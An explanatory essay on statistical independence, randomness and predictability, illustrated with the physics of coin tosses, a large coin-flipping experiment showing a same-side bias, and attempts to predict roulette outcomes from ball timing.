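# Independence as a modelling assumption: when outcomes can be treated as chance and when they are predictable in principle

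## What independence, randomness and predictability mean

In probability theory, two events are independent when learning that one happened does not change the probability of the other. Insurers, engineers and statisticians routinely assume independence because it lets them find the probability of a combination of events by multiplying the individual probabilities. Yet many of these events, including coin tosses, have physical causes that somebody could in principle measure. Whether that matters depends on what the assumption means, and in everyday speech people often confuse independence with randomness and with being hard to predict.

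Somebody tosses a coin ten times. Ann knows only that the coin is fair. Ben doesn't know whether it is fair. He started out thinking it equally likely to be an ordinary coin or one with two heads, and he has seen the first toss come up heads. Carla has instruments that measure the coin's speed and spin at each launch. Suppose she can use these measurements to work out which face will end on top before the coin lands.

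Ann gives heads on the second toss a probability of 1/2, and learning the result of the first toss wouldn't change that. Ben initially thought the coin was equally likely to be two-headed or fair, so he gave heads a probability of 3/4 on any toss. A two-headed coin is twice as likely as a fair one to land heads, so after seeing a head on the first toss, he raises his probability for the second to 5/6. Carla uses her measurements to give heads on the second toss a probability of either 0 or 1, and learning the first result wouldn't change it. The tosses are therefore independent for Ann and Carla but dependent for Ben.

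Whether events are independent depends on the probabilities assigned to them, so the same tosses of the same coin can be independent under one assignment and dependent under another. Mongin (2017), in *Bayesian Decision Theory and Stochastic Independence*, describes independence as a property of given events for a given probability measure, which is the function that gives each event its probability. The axioms of probability don't imply independence, so whoever builds the model has to assume it.

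### The definitions

Events A and B are independent when

P(A and B) = P(A)P(B).

Divide both sides by P(B), provided that it isn't zero, and the condition becomes P(A given B) = P(A). The product form makes it plain that the relation is symmetric. The conditional form is closer to what people mean by the word. *Conditional Plausibility Measures and Bayesian Networks* (2014) treats it as the "footprint" that unrelatedness leaves on probabilities: if two events have nothing to do with each other, learning either should not alter the probability of the other. (A footprint is weaker than the thing that made it, and this will matter below.)

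Each observer can test for independence by comparing the probability of two heads with the product of the separate probabilities. Ann gives two heads in a row 1/4, which equals 1/2 × 1/2, so the tosses are independent for her. They were not independent for Ben before the first toss, because he gave two heads 5/8 and the product of his separate probabilities is only 9/16. Carla's probabilities are all 0 or 1, so her products always match. Oddly, this makes an event of probability 1 independent even of itself, because 1 = 1 × 1. Miller (2018) reports that the philosophers Fitelson and Hájek find this perhaps tolerable for events of probability 1 but intolerable for events of probability 0, and that they want to define independence from conditional probability instead. The oddity is harmless in ordinary calculation, because Carla is already certain of the results and has nothing more to learn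 about the tosses.

A set of more than two events is mutually independent when the product rule holds for every pair, every triple, and so on up to the whole set. That makes four equations for three events and 1,013 for ten.

Checking the pairs alone is not enough. The mathematician Sonin (2017), in *Independent Events in a Simple Random Experiment and the Meaning of Independence*, gives a neat example. Flip two fair coins, then place a third coin by hand, heads up if the first two differ and tails up if they match. Four results are possible, each with probability 1/4:

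| First coin | Second coin | Third coin |
|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | tails |
| heads | tails | heads |
| tails | heads | heads |
| tails | tails | tails |

Each coin shows heads in two of the four rows, so its probability of heads is 1/2. Any two coins both show heads in exactly one row, which gives the probability of 1/4 that the product rule requires, so every pair is independent. But the three coins are not mutually independent, because that would require three heads to have probability 1/8, and three heads never occur. Somebody who has seen the first two coins can work out the third, even though seeing the first alone doesn't help to predict it.

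The equation for the whole set also doesn't guarantee that the pairs are independent. If C is an impossible event, then P(A and B and C) and P(A)P(B)P(C) are both zero, however strongly A and B depend on each other.

Conditional independence is the same product rule applied once the value of some third quantity is known: P(A and B given C) = P(A given C)P(B given C). Learning that value can remove a dependence or create one. Ben's tosses are dependent only because he doesn't know which kind of coin he has. Once he knows, one toss no longer bears on the next. In the three-coin example, the first two coins are independent, but given that the third shows heads, they must differ, so the result of one determines the result of the other.

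Trials are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) when they are mutually independent and share the same probabilities. Ann's ten tosses meet both conditions. As Ben saw his tosses at the start, they were identically distributed, with a 3/4 probability of heads each time, but not independent.

Sun (2026), in *Revisiting the logical independence*, objects to making independence depend on whose probabilities are used. Sun imagines two coins of unknown bias. One observer gives heads a probability of 1/4 on the first coin and 3/4 on the second, and another reverses these figures. Both treat the coins as independent, so both give two heads a probability of 3/16. A third observer, who averages their probabilities, gets 1/2 for heads on each coin but still 3/16 for two heads, where independence would require 1/4. Sun concludes that the usual definition is meaningless from the third observer's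 point of view, and prefers logical independence, which requires only that all four combinations (both events, neither, or either one alone) be possible.

That seems too quick. The averaging observer doesn't know which of the other two to believe. A head on the first coin is evidence for the one who expected it, and that person also expects tails on the second coin. So the probability of heads on the second coin should fall, and it does, from 1/2 to 3/8. The dependence affects what the observer should expect, even though neither coin affects the other. Logical independence cannot capture this, or anything else that comes in degrees. Two coins that match 999 times in 1,000 would still be logically independent. Sun does prove that whenever a family of events meets a stronger version of the condition, the events are independent in the ordinary sense under some probability measure, but that measure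 need not be the right one for these two coins.

### Separate sources, and information that makes no difference

Sonin mainly counts the independent pairs of events for one flip of a fair coin and one roll of a fair die. There are twelve equally likely outcomes, and an event is any set of those outcomes, so there are 4,096 events and about 8.4 million pairs of them. Excluding the impossible event and the certain event, which are independent of every event, 888,888 of the pairs are independent.

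If event A contains a of 12 equally likely outcomes, event B contains b, and they share d, the events are independent exactly when d/12 = (a/12)(b/12), or ab = 12d. An event with three outcomes and an event with four are therefore independent if they share exactly one. With 11 or 13 equally likely outcomes, there would be no independent pairs, because a prime number cannot divide the product of two smaller positive whole numbers.

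Very few of the 888,888 pairs are the kind that textbooks use this experiment to illustrate. For example, "the die shows an even number" and "the die shows four or less" have probabilities 1/2 and 2/3. The probability of both (a two or a four) is 1/3, the product of the two, so the events are independent even though one roll of one die determines both.

Sonin concludes that one definition of independence covers two ideas. In the first, events come from separate sources of randomness, such as a coin and a die. In the second, learning B doesn't change the probability of A, for whatever reason, which may be a numerical coincidence. Sonin suggests telling them apart by changing the probabilities. Suppose the die is loaded so that a six comes up 25% of the time and each other face 15% of the time. "Even" then has probability 0.55 and "four or less" has probability 0.6. These multiply to 0.33,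 but the probability of both is 0.30, so the two events, which are independent when the die is fair, no longer are. But any event about the coin alone stays independent of any event about the die alone, however the coin and the die are biased. Sonin puts the number of pairs that stay independent at about a hundred. There are two such events for the coin and 62 for the die, which makes 124 pairs out of 888,888.

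The three-coin example fails the same test. If the two flipped coins each land heads 60% of the time, the third shows heads with probability 0.48, and the first and third show heads together with probability 0.24. If they were independent, that probability would be 0.6 × 0.48 = 0.288. So even pairwise independence depended on the coins being exactly fair.

Mongin's paper uses choices to explain what it means for information to make no difference. Mongin's example is a corn producer who must decide how much land to cultivate without knowing either the weather or the demand for corn. Suppose that learning the weather would never change how the producer ranks bets on demand, and that learning demand would never change how the producer ranks bets on the weather. Mongin proves that, under some background conditions, the producer then acts as if maximising expected utility, with the probability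 of each combination of weather and demand equal to the product of their separate probabilities. This gives independence a meaning in terms of behaviour, which the statistician Leonard Savage's standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty had left out. But the result describes a producer who already treats weather and demand as irrelevant to each other, and doesn't establish whether the producer should. If a drought could ruin the local economy, for example, the producer would have a good reason not to treat them that way.

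People who multiply probabilities usually infer from the events' separate sources that one event gives no information about the other. For example, they may reason that because two machines stand in different buildings, the failure of one has no bearing on the failure of the other. This inference is safe for a coin and a die with known biases. It fails for Sun's averaging observer, because the coins are physically separate but the result of one is still evidence about another. Andrei Kolmogorov, who gave probability theory its modern axioms in 1933, thought that saying when real events may count as independent was one of the most important problems in the philosophy of science, but he left it outside the scope of his book.

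### Random processes, irregular sequences and prediction

The word "random" also has two uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* distinguishes random processes from random products. A process is random when its outcomes happen by chance, where a chance is a probability that belongs to the process itself and does not merely express someone's ignorance. The outcome alone doesn't show whether the process was random, because a tossed coin and a coin placed heads up can both end up showing heads. A product, usually a long sequence of results, is random when it is irregular, regardless of the process that produced it.

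The sequence 101010… has as many ones as zeros, but nobody would call it random. A stricter test requires all blocks of digits of the same length to appear equally often in the long run, so that a given run of digits is no more likely to be followed by a one than by a zero. The Champernowne sequence, made by writing the whole numbers in binary one after another (011011100101110111…), passes this test, yet anybody who knows the rule can work out its millionth digit. A better criterion, which goes back to Kolmogorov, is that a sequence is random if it can't be compressed, meaning that no computer program appreciably shorter than the sequence will print it. Most sequences meet this standard, because any given method of compression can shorten at most one sequence in 1,024 by exactly ten binary digits.

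A random process can produce a regular sequence. Twenty tosses of a fair coin give twenty heads about once in a million attempts, as often as they give any other particular sequence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses the example of a fair coin that lands heads more than 700 times in 1,000 tosses. The probability of this is tiny but not zero, and every such sequence is compressible. A process that isn't random can also produce an irregular result. A researcher who wants an unbiased sample of incomes could pick everybody whose minute of birth ends in 7, as long as that digit has nothing to do with income. An irregular record is therefore only some evidence that chance produced it. Chance processes also don't always produce independent results. If you draw balls from an urn without putting them back, each draw changes the odds for the next.

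Determinism is the thesis that the state of a system at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes its later states. Predictability, by contrast, depends on what a forecaster can measure and compute. In the early nineteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace linked the two by imagining an intelligence that knew every force and position in the universe, and to which nothing would be uncertain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* argues that the two have no logical connection for people or any other finite agent inside the world. Forecasts of a deterministic system can fail if the system is chaotic, because small differences in its starting state grow rapidly. An indeterministic process could also be highly predictable, for example if it gave the same result by pure chance 999 times in 1,000.

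An outcome is predictable in principle if an observer with enough information and computing power could forecast it from the facts that determine it. Ann's coin is predictable in principle from the physics of the toss, though Ann herself can only guess. Kolmogorov (1969) calls an event random with respect to a stated set of conditions if, under those conditions, it sometimes occurs and sometimes doesn't. In his example, some lamps of the same type from one factory burn for more than 2,000 hours and others fail sooner, so a long life is random relative to the condition "made in this factory". It need not be random relative to a fuller description of the lamp. Similarly, heads is random relative to "somebody tossed the coin" but not relative to Carla's measurements.

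Independence and unpredictability are different properties, and neither implies the other. Two events are independent if learning about one doesn't change the probability of the other. An event is more predictable the closer its probability is to 0 or 1, given everything the forecaster knows. The tosses are independent for both Ann and Carla, but Carla can predict every toss and Ann can't predict any. For Ben the tosses are dependent, yet after seeing a head he still has a one in six chance of being wrong about the next toss.

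## Why a deterministic coin toss behaves like chance

Ann, unlike Carla, can't measure the launch, so she gives heads a probability of 1/2. But her ignorance doesn't explain why about half of a long series of tosses land heads, or why the result of one toss is little help in predicting the next. If physics determines the result of every toss, these regularities must come from the physics, the way people toss coins, or both.

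In *The Probability of Heads*, Keller (1986) asks why we should regard a coin toss as random when the laws of motion determine it, and why heads has a definite probability no matter who tosses the coin. His answer builds on an older idea about wheels.

### Thin strips of heads and tails

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré imagined a wheel with a great many equal sectors, alternately red and black. Somebody spins it fast, and the initial speed determines which colour stops at the pointer. The probability of red depends very little on the exact shape of the probability distribution of initial speeds. Nobody knows this distribution, and Poincaré called it an arbitrary function.

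Keller's analysis of a wheel that slows under steady friction shows why. The wheel turns through an angle proportional to the square of its initial speed. If it has 36 sectors, alternately red and black, and turns ten times before stopping, a 0.14% change in initial speed moves it on by one sector and changes the colour. The speeds that give red and those that give black therefore alternate in narrow bands, and any smooth spread of speeds covers both about equally. The mathematician Eberhard Hopf developed this into a general theory in the 1930s, now called the method of arbitrary functions.

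Keller applied the method to a coin. He simplified its initial conditions, the exact physical state in which it starts, to two numbers, the upward speed of the launch and the rate of spin. The coin in the model has no thickness and starts flat, with heads up. It spins about a horizontal axis, meets no air resistance and lands without bouncing. A coin launched at speed u is in the air for a time 2u/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The number of turns is that time multiplied by the rate of spin. The coin lands heads if this number is within a quarter of a turn of a whole number, and tails otherwise.

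A coin that starts heads up, spins at 40 turns a second and stays in the air for half a second turns 20 times and lands heads. If it spins 2.5% faster, at 41 turns a second, it turns 20½ times and lands tails. At 42 turns a second it lands heads again. Catching the coin about three centimetres higher also reverses the result, because near the end of its flight it falls that far in an eightieth of a second, the time it takes to make half a turn.

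These figures are realistic. Keller calculated that a coin that rises a foot spends half a second in the air. The statistician Persi Diaconis watched ordinary tosses under a stroboscope and found that the coins spun about 38 times a second, or 19 turns per toss.

On a graph of launch speed against spin, the combinations that give heads and tails form alternating strips. At any given launch speed, the strips are equally wide, except the lowest, which is half as wide as the rest. The width is half a turn divided by the time in the air, so the strips get thinner as the launch gets faster. For a coin that turns N times, the width of a strip is 1/(2N) of the coin's spin, which is 2.5% for 20 turns.

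How much does a person's spin have to vary before the starting side stops mattering? Suppose that the coin always starts heads up and always stays in the air for exactly half a second, and that its spin follows a bell curve centred on 40 turns a second. The probability of heads then depends on the standard deviation, a measure of how far the spin typically strays from its average:

| Standard deviation of the spin (turns a second) | Probability of heads |
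|---|---|
| 0.25 | 95.4% |
| 0.5 | 68.5% |
| 1 | 50.5% |
| 2 | 50.0000002% |

A person whose spin varies by 5% has already lost every practical trace of the starting side, even with perfect timing.

Keller proved that for any continuous spread of launches, not just a bell curve, the probability of heads approaches 1/2 as the spread is shifted towards higher launch speeds. The probability approaches 1/2 because the strips have equal widths. People usually justify the 1/2 by the likeness of the two faces, but that can't be the reason here, because the coin in the model always starts heads up.

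Coins thick enough to land on their edge can be used to test the physics against the argument from symmetry. The mathematician John von Neumann is said to have calculated that a coin would land on heads, tails and edge equally often if its thickness were about 0.354 of its diameter, which is right if every orientation in space is equally likely. But a coin that spins end over end passes through only one circle of orientations. Yong and Mahadevan (2010), in *Probability, geometry, and dynamics in the toss of a thick coin*, calculate that the ratio should then be 1/√3, or about 0.577. A coin of those proportions would land on its edge a third of the time when spinning end over end, but half the time if every orientation were equally likely.

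Yong and Mahadevan glued American quarters into stacks, cut thicker coins from an aluminium rod, and tossed each one 100 times into a pan of rice covered with plastic film. Over the whole range of thicknesses, the squared errors of the predictions added up to 0.20 for the symmetry argument and 0.01 for the physical theory. With 100 tosses per coin, each measured frequency has a sampling error of about five percentage points, but the two theories' predictions differ enough for the comparison to be convincing.

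A coin toss can behave like chance without being chaotic. In Keller's model, a small difference in spin adds up steadily with each turn until it amounts to half a turn. Bouncing makes the result much more sensitive to small differences. *Dynamics and Probability in the Toss of a Coin* (Li, 2023) cites earlier work in which bouncing made the toss fairer.

### Microconstancy and its limits

The philosopher Michael Strevens, in *Probability Out Of Determinism*, calls processes like the wheel and the coin microconstant. A process is microconstant for an outcome if the same proportion of initial conditions produces that outcome within any small, but not too small, range. Strevens calls this proportion the strike ratio. It is 1/2 for heads in Keller's model, and would be 1/3 for red on a wheel with a third of its sectors painted red.

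When a process is microconstant, the probability of the outcome is close to the strike ratio for any spread of initial conditions that is nearly flat across neighbouring strips, even if the spread is lopsided or has several broad humps. The even strips come from the coin's physics and the smooth spread has to come from the person tossing it, but either can be missing.

Launches can be too precise for a coin toss to behave like chance. TPR's *The Not So Random Coin Toss* (2004), a radio report, describes a mechanical coin flipper that Harvard engineers built for Diaconis. When it launched a coin in exactly the same way, the coin landed in exactly the same way. The coin was as sensitive to its launch as any other, but all the machine's launches fell inside one strip of launch conditions that give the same result.

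The strips can also be too wide for the toss to behave like chance. When a coin turns only twice, each strip is 25% as wide as the coin's average spin. If the spin has the same 5% standard deviation that removed the influence of the starting side at 20 turns, a coin that starts heads up and averages two turns will land heads 98.8% of the time.

A wide spread of spin speeds isn't enough if it falls unevenly between the strips for heads and the strips for tails. Suppose a trained person can spin a coin at 38, 40 or 42 turns a second, but never at speeds in between. If the coin starts heads up and spends half a second in the air, it makes 19, 20 or 21 turns and always lands heads. These speeds span several strips but miss every strip for tails. Some devices don't have even strips. Strevens notes that a wheel that wobbles on its axis might well not be microconstant.

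Keller and Hopf both relied on what happens as speeds grow without limit, where the strips become so thin that almost any continuous spread is smooth enough. Strevens objects that no human spins a wheel infinitely fast, and that a wheel's behaviour at impossible speeds is irrelevant to its behaviour at ordinary ones. That seems right, but it does little to weaken the argument for the coin, because the table shows that at 40 turns a second the strips are already thin compared with the variation in a normal toss.

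A more serious worry is that the method assumes a smooth spread of launches without explaining it. If a croupier's muscles are as deterministic as the wheel, the probabilities of different launch speeds need explaining just as the probabilities of the outcomes did. Strevens accepts this, and proposes to start from how often different launch speeds actually occur in long series of spins, without assigning them any probabilities. The method therefore replaces the strong assumption that heads comes up half the time with the much weaker one that launches vary smoothly over a few per cent, but it doesn't derive probability from physics alone.

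A similar argument applies to independence. Somebody who has just tossed a coin hard will probably toss it hard again, so the spins of successive tosses are unlikely to be independent. The results can still be very nearly independent. According to Strevens, this depends on how pairs of spins are distributed. If the distribution is smooth on the scale of the strips, each of the four combinations of heads and tails takes up about a quarter of it.

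Successive tosses can be nearly independent even when their spins are correlated, as long as the spins differ enough. Suppose the spin has a standard deviation of 2 turns a second, and the correlation between one toss and the next is 0.8, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. With the same bell curves and half-second flight, a head raises the probability of another head from 50% to less than 50.02%. If the correlation is 0.99, the probability rises to about 77%. The number of turns then typically differs by only about a seventh of a turn from one toss to the next, much less than the half-turn width of a strip, so the second toss often falls in the same strip as the first.

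### Why the starting side has an advantage

In Keller's model, the coin spins perfectly end over end. When most people toss a coin, it also wobbles, and Persi Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery argued in 2007 that the wobble makes the coin slightly more likely to land with the same side up as when it left the hand.

It isn't obvious why the wobble would still matter after the first turn, since a coin keeps no record of its starting side. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, who later helped test the prediction, admits in Bayesian Spectacles' *Why Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Side They Started* that he had explained it to many audiences as "the wobble" without really understanding the physics.

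The coin's angular momentum explains this. You can picture it as an arrow that sums up the coin's rotation; for a spinning wheel, the arrow lies along the axle. If you ignore air resistance, nothing twists the coin in flight, so the arrow keeps pointing in the same direction. A second arrow, one unit long, sticks straight out of the heads face. For a round, uniform coin, this second arrow circles the first at a steady rate and at a constant angle, ψ. Keller's perfect toss has ψ = 90°. A coin that spins flat, like a frisbee, has ψ = 0° and never turns over.

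Suppose that the coin starts with heads facing straight up. The face arrow is vertical, and the angular momentum leans away from it by ψ. You can split the face arrow into two parts:

- One part lies along the angular momentum. It has length cos ψ and doesn't change during the flight. Because it leans by ψ, it contributes cos²ψ to the height of the arrow's tip.
- The other part is at right angles to the angular momentum and sweeps round it. Its contribution to the height swings between sin²ψ and −sin²ψ.

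When the arrow has gone through an angle θ of its circle, the height of its tip is therefore

height = cos²ψ + sin²ψ cos θ.

Heads, the starting side, is up whenever the height is positive. Without the constant term cos²ψ, the height would be positive for exactly half of the circle. Unless ψ is exactly 90°, the constant term is positive, so heads is up for more than half of the circle. Halfway round, the arrow has reached an angle of only 2ψ from the vertical. At ψ = 81° that is 162°, which is 18° short of fully upside down.

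In a vigorous toss the coin goes round many times, so the strip argument applies again and the catch is about equally likely to come at any point of the circle. The probability of landing on the starting side is then the fraction of the circle where the height is positive, or where cos θ is greater than −cot²ψ. For ψ between 45° and 135° this gives

P(same side) = 1/2 + (1/π) arcsin(cot²ψ).

Outside that range the coin never turns over and the probability is 1. Li obtains the same formula as a special case of a more general result and credits the formula to Diaconis, Holmes and Montgomery.

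At ψ = 81°, cot ψ is 0.158 and its square is 0.0251. The arcsine of a number this small is almost equal to the number, and dividing it by π gives 0.0080, so the coin lands on its starting side 50.8% of the time. The bias grows roughly with the square of the angle's distance from 90°, from 0.2 percentage points at 85° to 3.4 at 72° and nearly 11 at 60°. A few badly wobbling tosses can therefore account for much of a person's average bias.

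Diaconis, Holmes and Montgomery filmed 27 tosses with a high-speed camera to measure the angle. Putting those angles into the formula gave an average of 50.83%. The sample was small and the calculation leaves out air resistance, so the prediction still needed testing.

Tossing harder doesn't remove the bias, as Diaconis told Science News in 2004. More speed makes the strips thinner, but those for the starting side remain slightly wider than the others. In Strevens's terms, the wobbling coin is still microconstant, with a strike ratio of 0.508 for the starting side at ψ = 81°. Mahadevan and Yong (2011) point out in *Probability, physics, and the coin toss* that, in the extreme case, somebody who learned to make a coin only wobble while appearing to flip could win bet after bet.

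Uneven coins may be fairer than uniform ones. Li considers a coin that resists turning about one of its diameters slightly more than about another. Its face arrow tilts up and down as it circles, which can turn the coin over when a uniform coin would have kept the same face up. With the same 27 angles, Li gets a same-side probability of 50.45%, although the proof relies on a step that Li leaves as an open problem.

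### 350,757 flips

Famous coin-tossing experiments date back to the eighteenth century, but they can't be used to test the wobble model, mostly because the experimenters didn't record which side was up at the start. One exception is a set of 40,000 tosses by Janet Larwood and Priscilla Ku. Larwood always started with heads up and got heads 10,231 times out of 20,000, which suggests a bias toward the starting side. Ku always started with tails up and got tails 10,014 times out of 20,000, which does not suggest a bias.

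Su says in *Are Coins Fair?* that it would take about 250,000 tosses to tell 51% from 50% with any confidence. That is a strict standard, because the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error in an estimate) would be 0.1 percentage points after that many independent tosses, a tenth of the difference. Still, detecting a bias that varies from person to person takes more data than detecting a single fixed one.

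For *Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Same Side They Started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2025), 48 people, nearly all of them co-authors, flipped coins of 44 currencies and denominations a total of 350,757 times. Five students each contributed about 15,000 flips or more for their bachelor's theses, and one of them recruited a family member. Another 35 people took part in flipping marathons that lasted up to 12 hours, and seven more answered a call on Twitter. Participants caught the coins in the hand, repeated the flip if they dropped the coin, and filmed themselves.

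The coins landed on their starting side 178,079 times (50.8%), very close to the prediction. They landed heads 175,421 times (50.01%), so there was no sign that coins favour one face.

Individual rates ran from 0.487 to 0.601. The lowest rate means little because it comes from only 1,600 flips, which puts it about one standard error below a half. Nobody's rate was as much as two standard errors below a half. The highest rate comes from 2,800 flips and is more than ten standard errors above a half. This pattern fits the wobble model, in which a person can have a large same-side bias or almost none, but never a bias towards the opposite side.

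Four people had rates above 53%. Without them the overall rate falls to 50.6%, so they account for some but not all of the bias. An outside observer who watched the videos thought the people with the most extreme rates had visibly worse technique. But the recordings weren't good enough to measure anyone's wobble, so the experiment confirms the size of the predicted effect more directly than its cause.

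The bias also shrank as people went on flipping. Bartoš and colleagues estimate that it started at about 51.5% and had almost gone after some 10,000 flips, or around ten hours. They suggest that practice makes people flip with less wobble, but concede that tiredness or wandering attention might be responsible. They noticed the decline only after a reviewer suggested looking for such changes, so it deserves less confidence than the bias they set out to test. The participants also knew what the experiment was meant to show, and some could have nudged their coins towards that result, consciously or not. Bartoš and colleagues think this unlikely, given the videos and the close match with the prediction, but can't exclude it.

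### Fair on average but not independent

To make recording easier, each person chose the starting side at random (or by a set rule) only for the first flip in a sequence of about 100. Every later flip started from the side on which the previous one had landed. A coin that had just landed heads therefore started heads up and was slightly more likely to land heads again.

This is serial dependence, in which an outcome depends on earlier outcomes in the same sequence. It did not affect the overall share of heads, because runs of tails were as likely to continue as runs of heads. Someone who only counted heads and tails would have concluded that the coin was fair.

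With a constant same-side probability of 0.508, whether the wobble shows up as a bias towards one face, as dependence or not at all is up to the person who places the coin on the thumb:

| Starting side of each flip | Probability of heads | Probability of heads after a head |
|---|---|---|
| Always heads | 0.508 | 0.508 |
| Chosen at random every time | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The side on which the last flip landed | 0.5 | 0.508 |

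Only the last procedure makes successive flips dependent. The probability of two heads in a row is 0.5 × 0.508, or 0.254, compared with 0.25 if the flips were independent. The relative error from assuming independence is small for two flips but grows with the length of the run. Ten heads in a row have a probability of 1 in 1,024 if the flips are independent and about 1 in 888 if they are not. For the person with a rate of 0.601, the probability would be about 1 in 200.

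A gambler can also profit from knowing the starting side. Bartoš and colleagues calculate that someone who knew it and bet a dollar on each of 1,000 tosses, getting back two dollars or nothing each time, would come out 16 dollars ahead on average. On comparable bets, a casino would make about 5 dollars at blackjack against a player using the best strategy, and 27 dollars at single-zero roulette. They recommend hiding the starting side when a coin toss will decide something important. A bettor who doesn't know which side was up has no better than a 1/2 chance of winning, even though the coin wobbles as before.

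### How much evidence is in 350,757 flips?

Bartoš and colleagues measured the strength of their evidence with a Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. A Bayes factor of 10 in favour of a bias means the data are ten times as probable with a bias as without one.

The researchers first treated the flips as independent and identically distributed across people and coins. This assumption concerned whether each coin landed on its starting side, not whether it landed heads or tails, so it was consistent with the way they restarted the coins. Under it, the Bayes factor for a same-side bias was 1.76 × 10^17. They then compared 16 models, covering every combination of including or excluding a same-side bias, a heads-tails bias, differences between people and differences between coins. Once the analysis allowed for differences between people, the Bayes factor for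 an overall same-side bias fell to 2,359.

That is still strong evidence. Someone who initially gave a bias a 50% chance would end up 99.96% sure of it. But the first figure was too high by a factor of about 75 trillion because it assumed that people don't differ, and the Bayes factor for differences between people was 3.1 × 10^24.

The i.i.d. model treats all the flips as draws from one common rate, so each flip adds independent evidence about that rate. If people have different rates, 15,000 flips by one person give a precise estimate of that person's rate but much less information about people in general. One person's flips also tend to deviate from the average in the same direction, because a stable but unknown habit influences all of them. The precision of an estimate for the average person therefore depends more on the number of people (48) than on the number of flips (350,757).

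The estimates show the same loss of precision. Under the i.i.d. model, the 95% interval for the same-side rate runs from 50.6% to 50.9%. When the model allows the rate to differ between people, the interval runs from 50.5% to 51.5%, nearly three times as wide. About 41,000 independent flips would have given an interval of that width. Another 100,000 flips by the same 48 people would do little to narrow it, and practice would already have removed most of the wobble from their flips. Bartoš and colleagues therefore advise that further studies of the bias recruit many people for a few thousand flips each.

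## Predicting an outcome from the state of the device: roulette, cards and random number generators

People have forecast roulette in much the same way as the imaginary Carla, who forecasts coin tosses from the speed and spin of each launch. Card counters and codebreakers use different information, but they also forecast results that look random to everyone else.

### Timing a roulette ball

A European roulette wheel has 37 pockets. A winning one-chip bet on a single pocket returns 36 chips, so someone who bets at random loses 1/37 of the stake on average, or 2.7%. The croupier spins the wheel one way and the ball the other, and usually keeps accepting bets until shortly before the ball drops.

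Poincaré assumed that nobody could measure the speed of a wheel finely enough to predict the colour. A roulette player has an easier task, because they can time the ball after the launch and don't need to predict the exact pocket. A player who bets on 18 neighbouring pockets doubles their stake when they win, so they profit on average if they're right more than half the time.

Small and Tse (2012), in *Predicting the outcome of roulette*, model the ball's journey in stages. It begins in the rim, a circular track at the top of the fixed, sloping bowl around the wheel. Friction slows the ball at a roughly constant rate, and the ball stays in the rim as long as

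ω² > (g/r) tan α,

where ω is its angular speed, r the radius of the rim, g the acceleration due to gravity and α the slope of the bowl. On a level table the ball therefore always leaves the rim at the same critical speed. A harder throw only keeps it up there longer. If the ball now circles at ω₀ turns a second, loses d turns a second every second, and has a critical speed of ω_c, it will leave the rim after (ω₀ − ω_c)/d seconds and (ω₀² − ω_c²)/(2d) turns.

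The ball then spirals down the bowl, which takes the same time on every spin because the ball always starts down at the same speed. At the bottom it meets a ring of metal deflectors. The model predicts which part of the wheel will be below the ball at that moment, so the player has to time the wheel as well. The deflectors and the ridges between the pockets then scatter the ball, and Small and Tse treat the scatter as chance.

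Suppose a ball circles at 0.8 turns a second, slows by 0.05 turns a second every second, and leaves the rim when its speed falls to 0.5 turns a second. It will leave after 6 seconds and 3.9 turns. If the player underestimates its speed by 1%, the ball will stay up about 0.16 seconds longer than predicted and travel an extra 0.13 turns. In that extra time, a wheel that turns once every three seconds will move another 0.05 turns in the opposite direction. The prediction will be wrong by about seven pockets, even before any scatter. That is too inaccurate to name the exact pocket but accurate enough to pick the right half of the wheel.

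Small and Tse first tried timing the ball and wheel by hand. They picked the correct half of the wheel in 13 of 22 trials, which would have given a return of 18%. This is weak evidence. They report a p-value (the probability of doing at least this well by luck) below 0.15, but somebody guessing at random among sections of 18 pockets would get 13 or more right about 22% of the time. The standard error of the return is about 21 percentage points, and two fewer hits would have eliminated the profit. They also named the exact pocket three times, which a guesser would do about once in 50 such experiments. They say in their abstract that the method demonstrates "an expected return of at least 18%", but 22 trials are far too few to support that claim.

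Their second experiment had 700 trials, filmed at about 90 pictures a second by a camera above a level, casino-grade wheel. They counted how often the ball landed in the predicted pocket, one pocket beyond it, and so on round the wheel. Seven of the 37 counts fell outside the range that chance would produce 90% of the time. Chance alone would put about four outside that range on average, and seven or more about 7% of the time, so the overall pattern is only weak evidence that the predictions worked.

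The result for the predicted pocket is better evidence, because the model specified it in advance. Chance would put the ball there about 19 times in 700. The actual count was above the range that chance would produce 99% of the time, so it was roughly 30 or more. The ball also landed unusually rarely in a pocket about a quarter of the wheel before the target, which it could have reached only by bouncing backwards. The model seems to predict something, but on a level wheel the ball's scatter hides most of the effect. Small and Tse call the margin for profit "quite slim".

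### Thorp's computer and the tilted table

The mathematician Edward Thorp had reported much larger returns. *The Invention of the First Wearable Computer* (Thorp, 1998) describes how he and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, bought a regulation wheel for $1,500 and set it up in Shannon's house in 1960. They practised until their typical timing error fell from 0.03 to 0.01 seconds. Then they built a computer the size of a cigarette pack, which the wearer operated with switches under the big toes. It played a repeating scale of eight tones, and the last tone before it stopped indicated which eighth of the wheel to bet on.

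Thorp gives an expected return of 44% for the best single number and 43% for the best eighth of the wheel, with a typical total error of about ten pockets. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten pockets, the ball is about 1.52 times as likely to land in the best pocket as it would be by chance. An American wheel has 38 pockets, so each dollar bet returns an average of 1.52 × 36/38, or about $1.44, which matches Thorp's figure for a single number. With a standard deviation of 16 pockets, the factor is only 1.06, which barely covers the casino's advantage. Thorp also gives 16 pockets as the limit for a profit.

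But the 44% is an expected return from laboratory work, not a record of winnings. In Las Vegas in 1961 the wires to the earpiece kept breaking, and the Thorps and the Shannons never got beyond betting with ten-cent chips. If the predictions from Small and Tse's camera had been as sharp as those in the laboratory, about 16 of their 37 positions should have been outside the 90% range, rather than seven.

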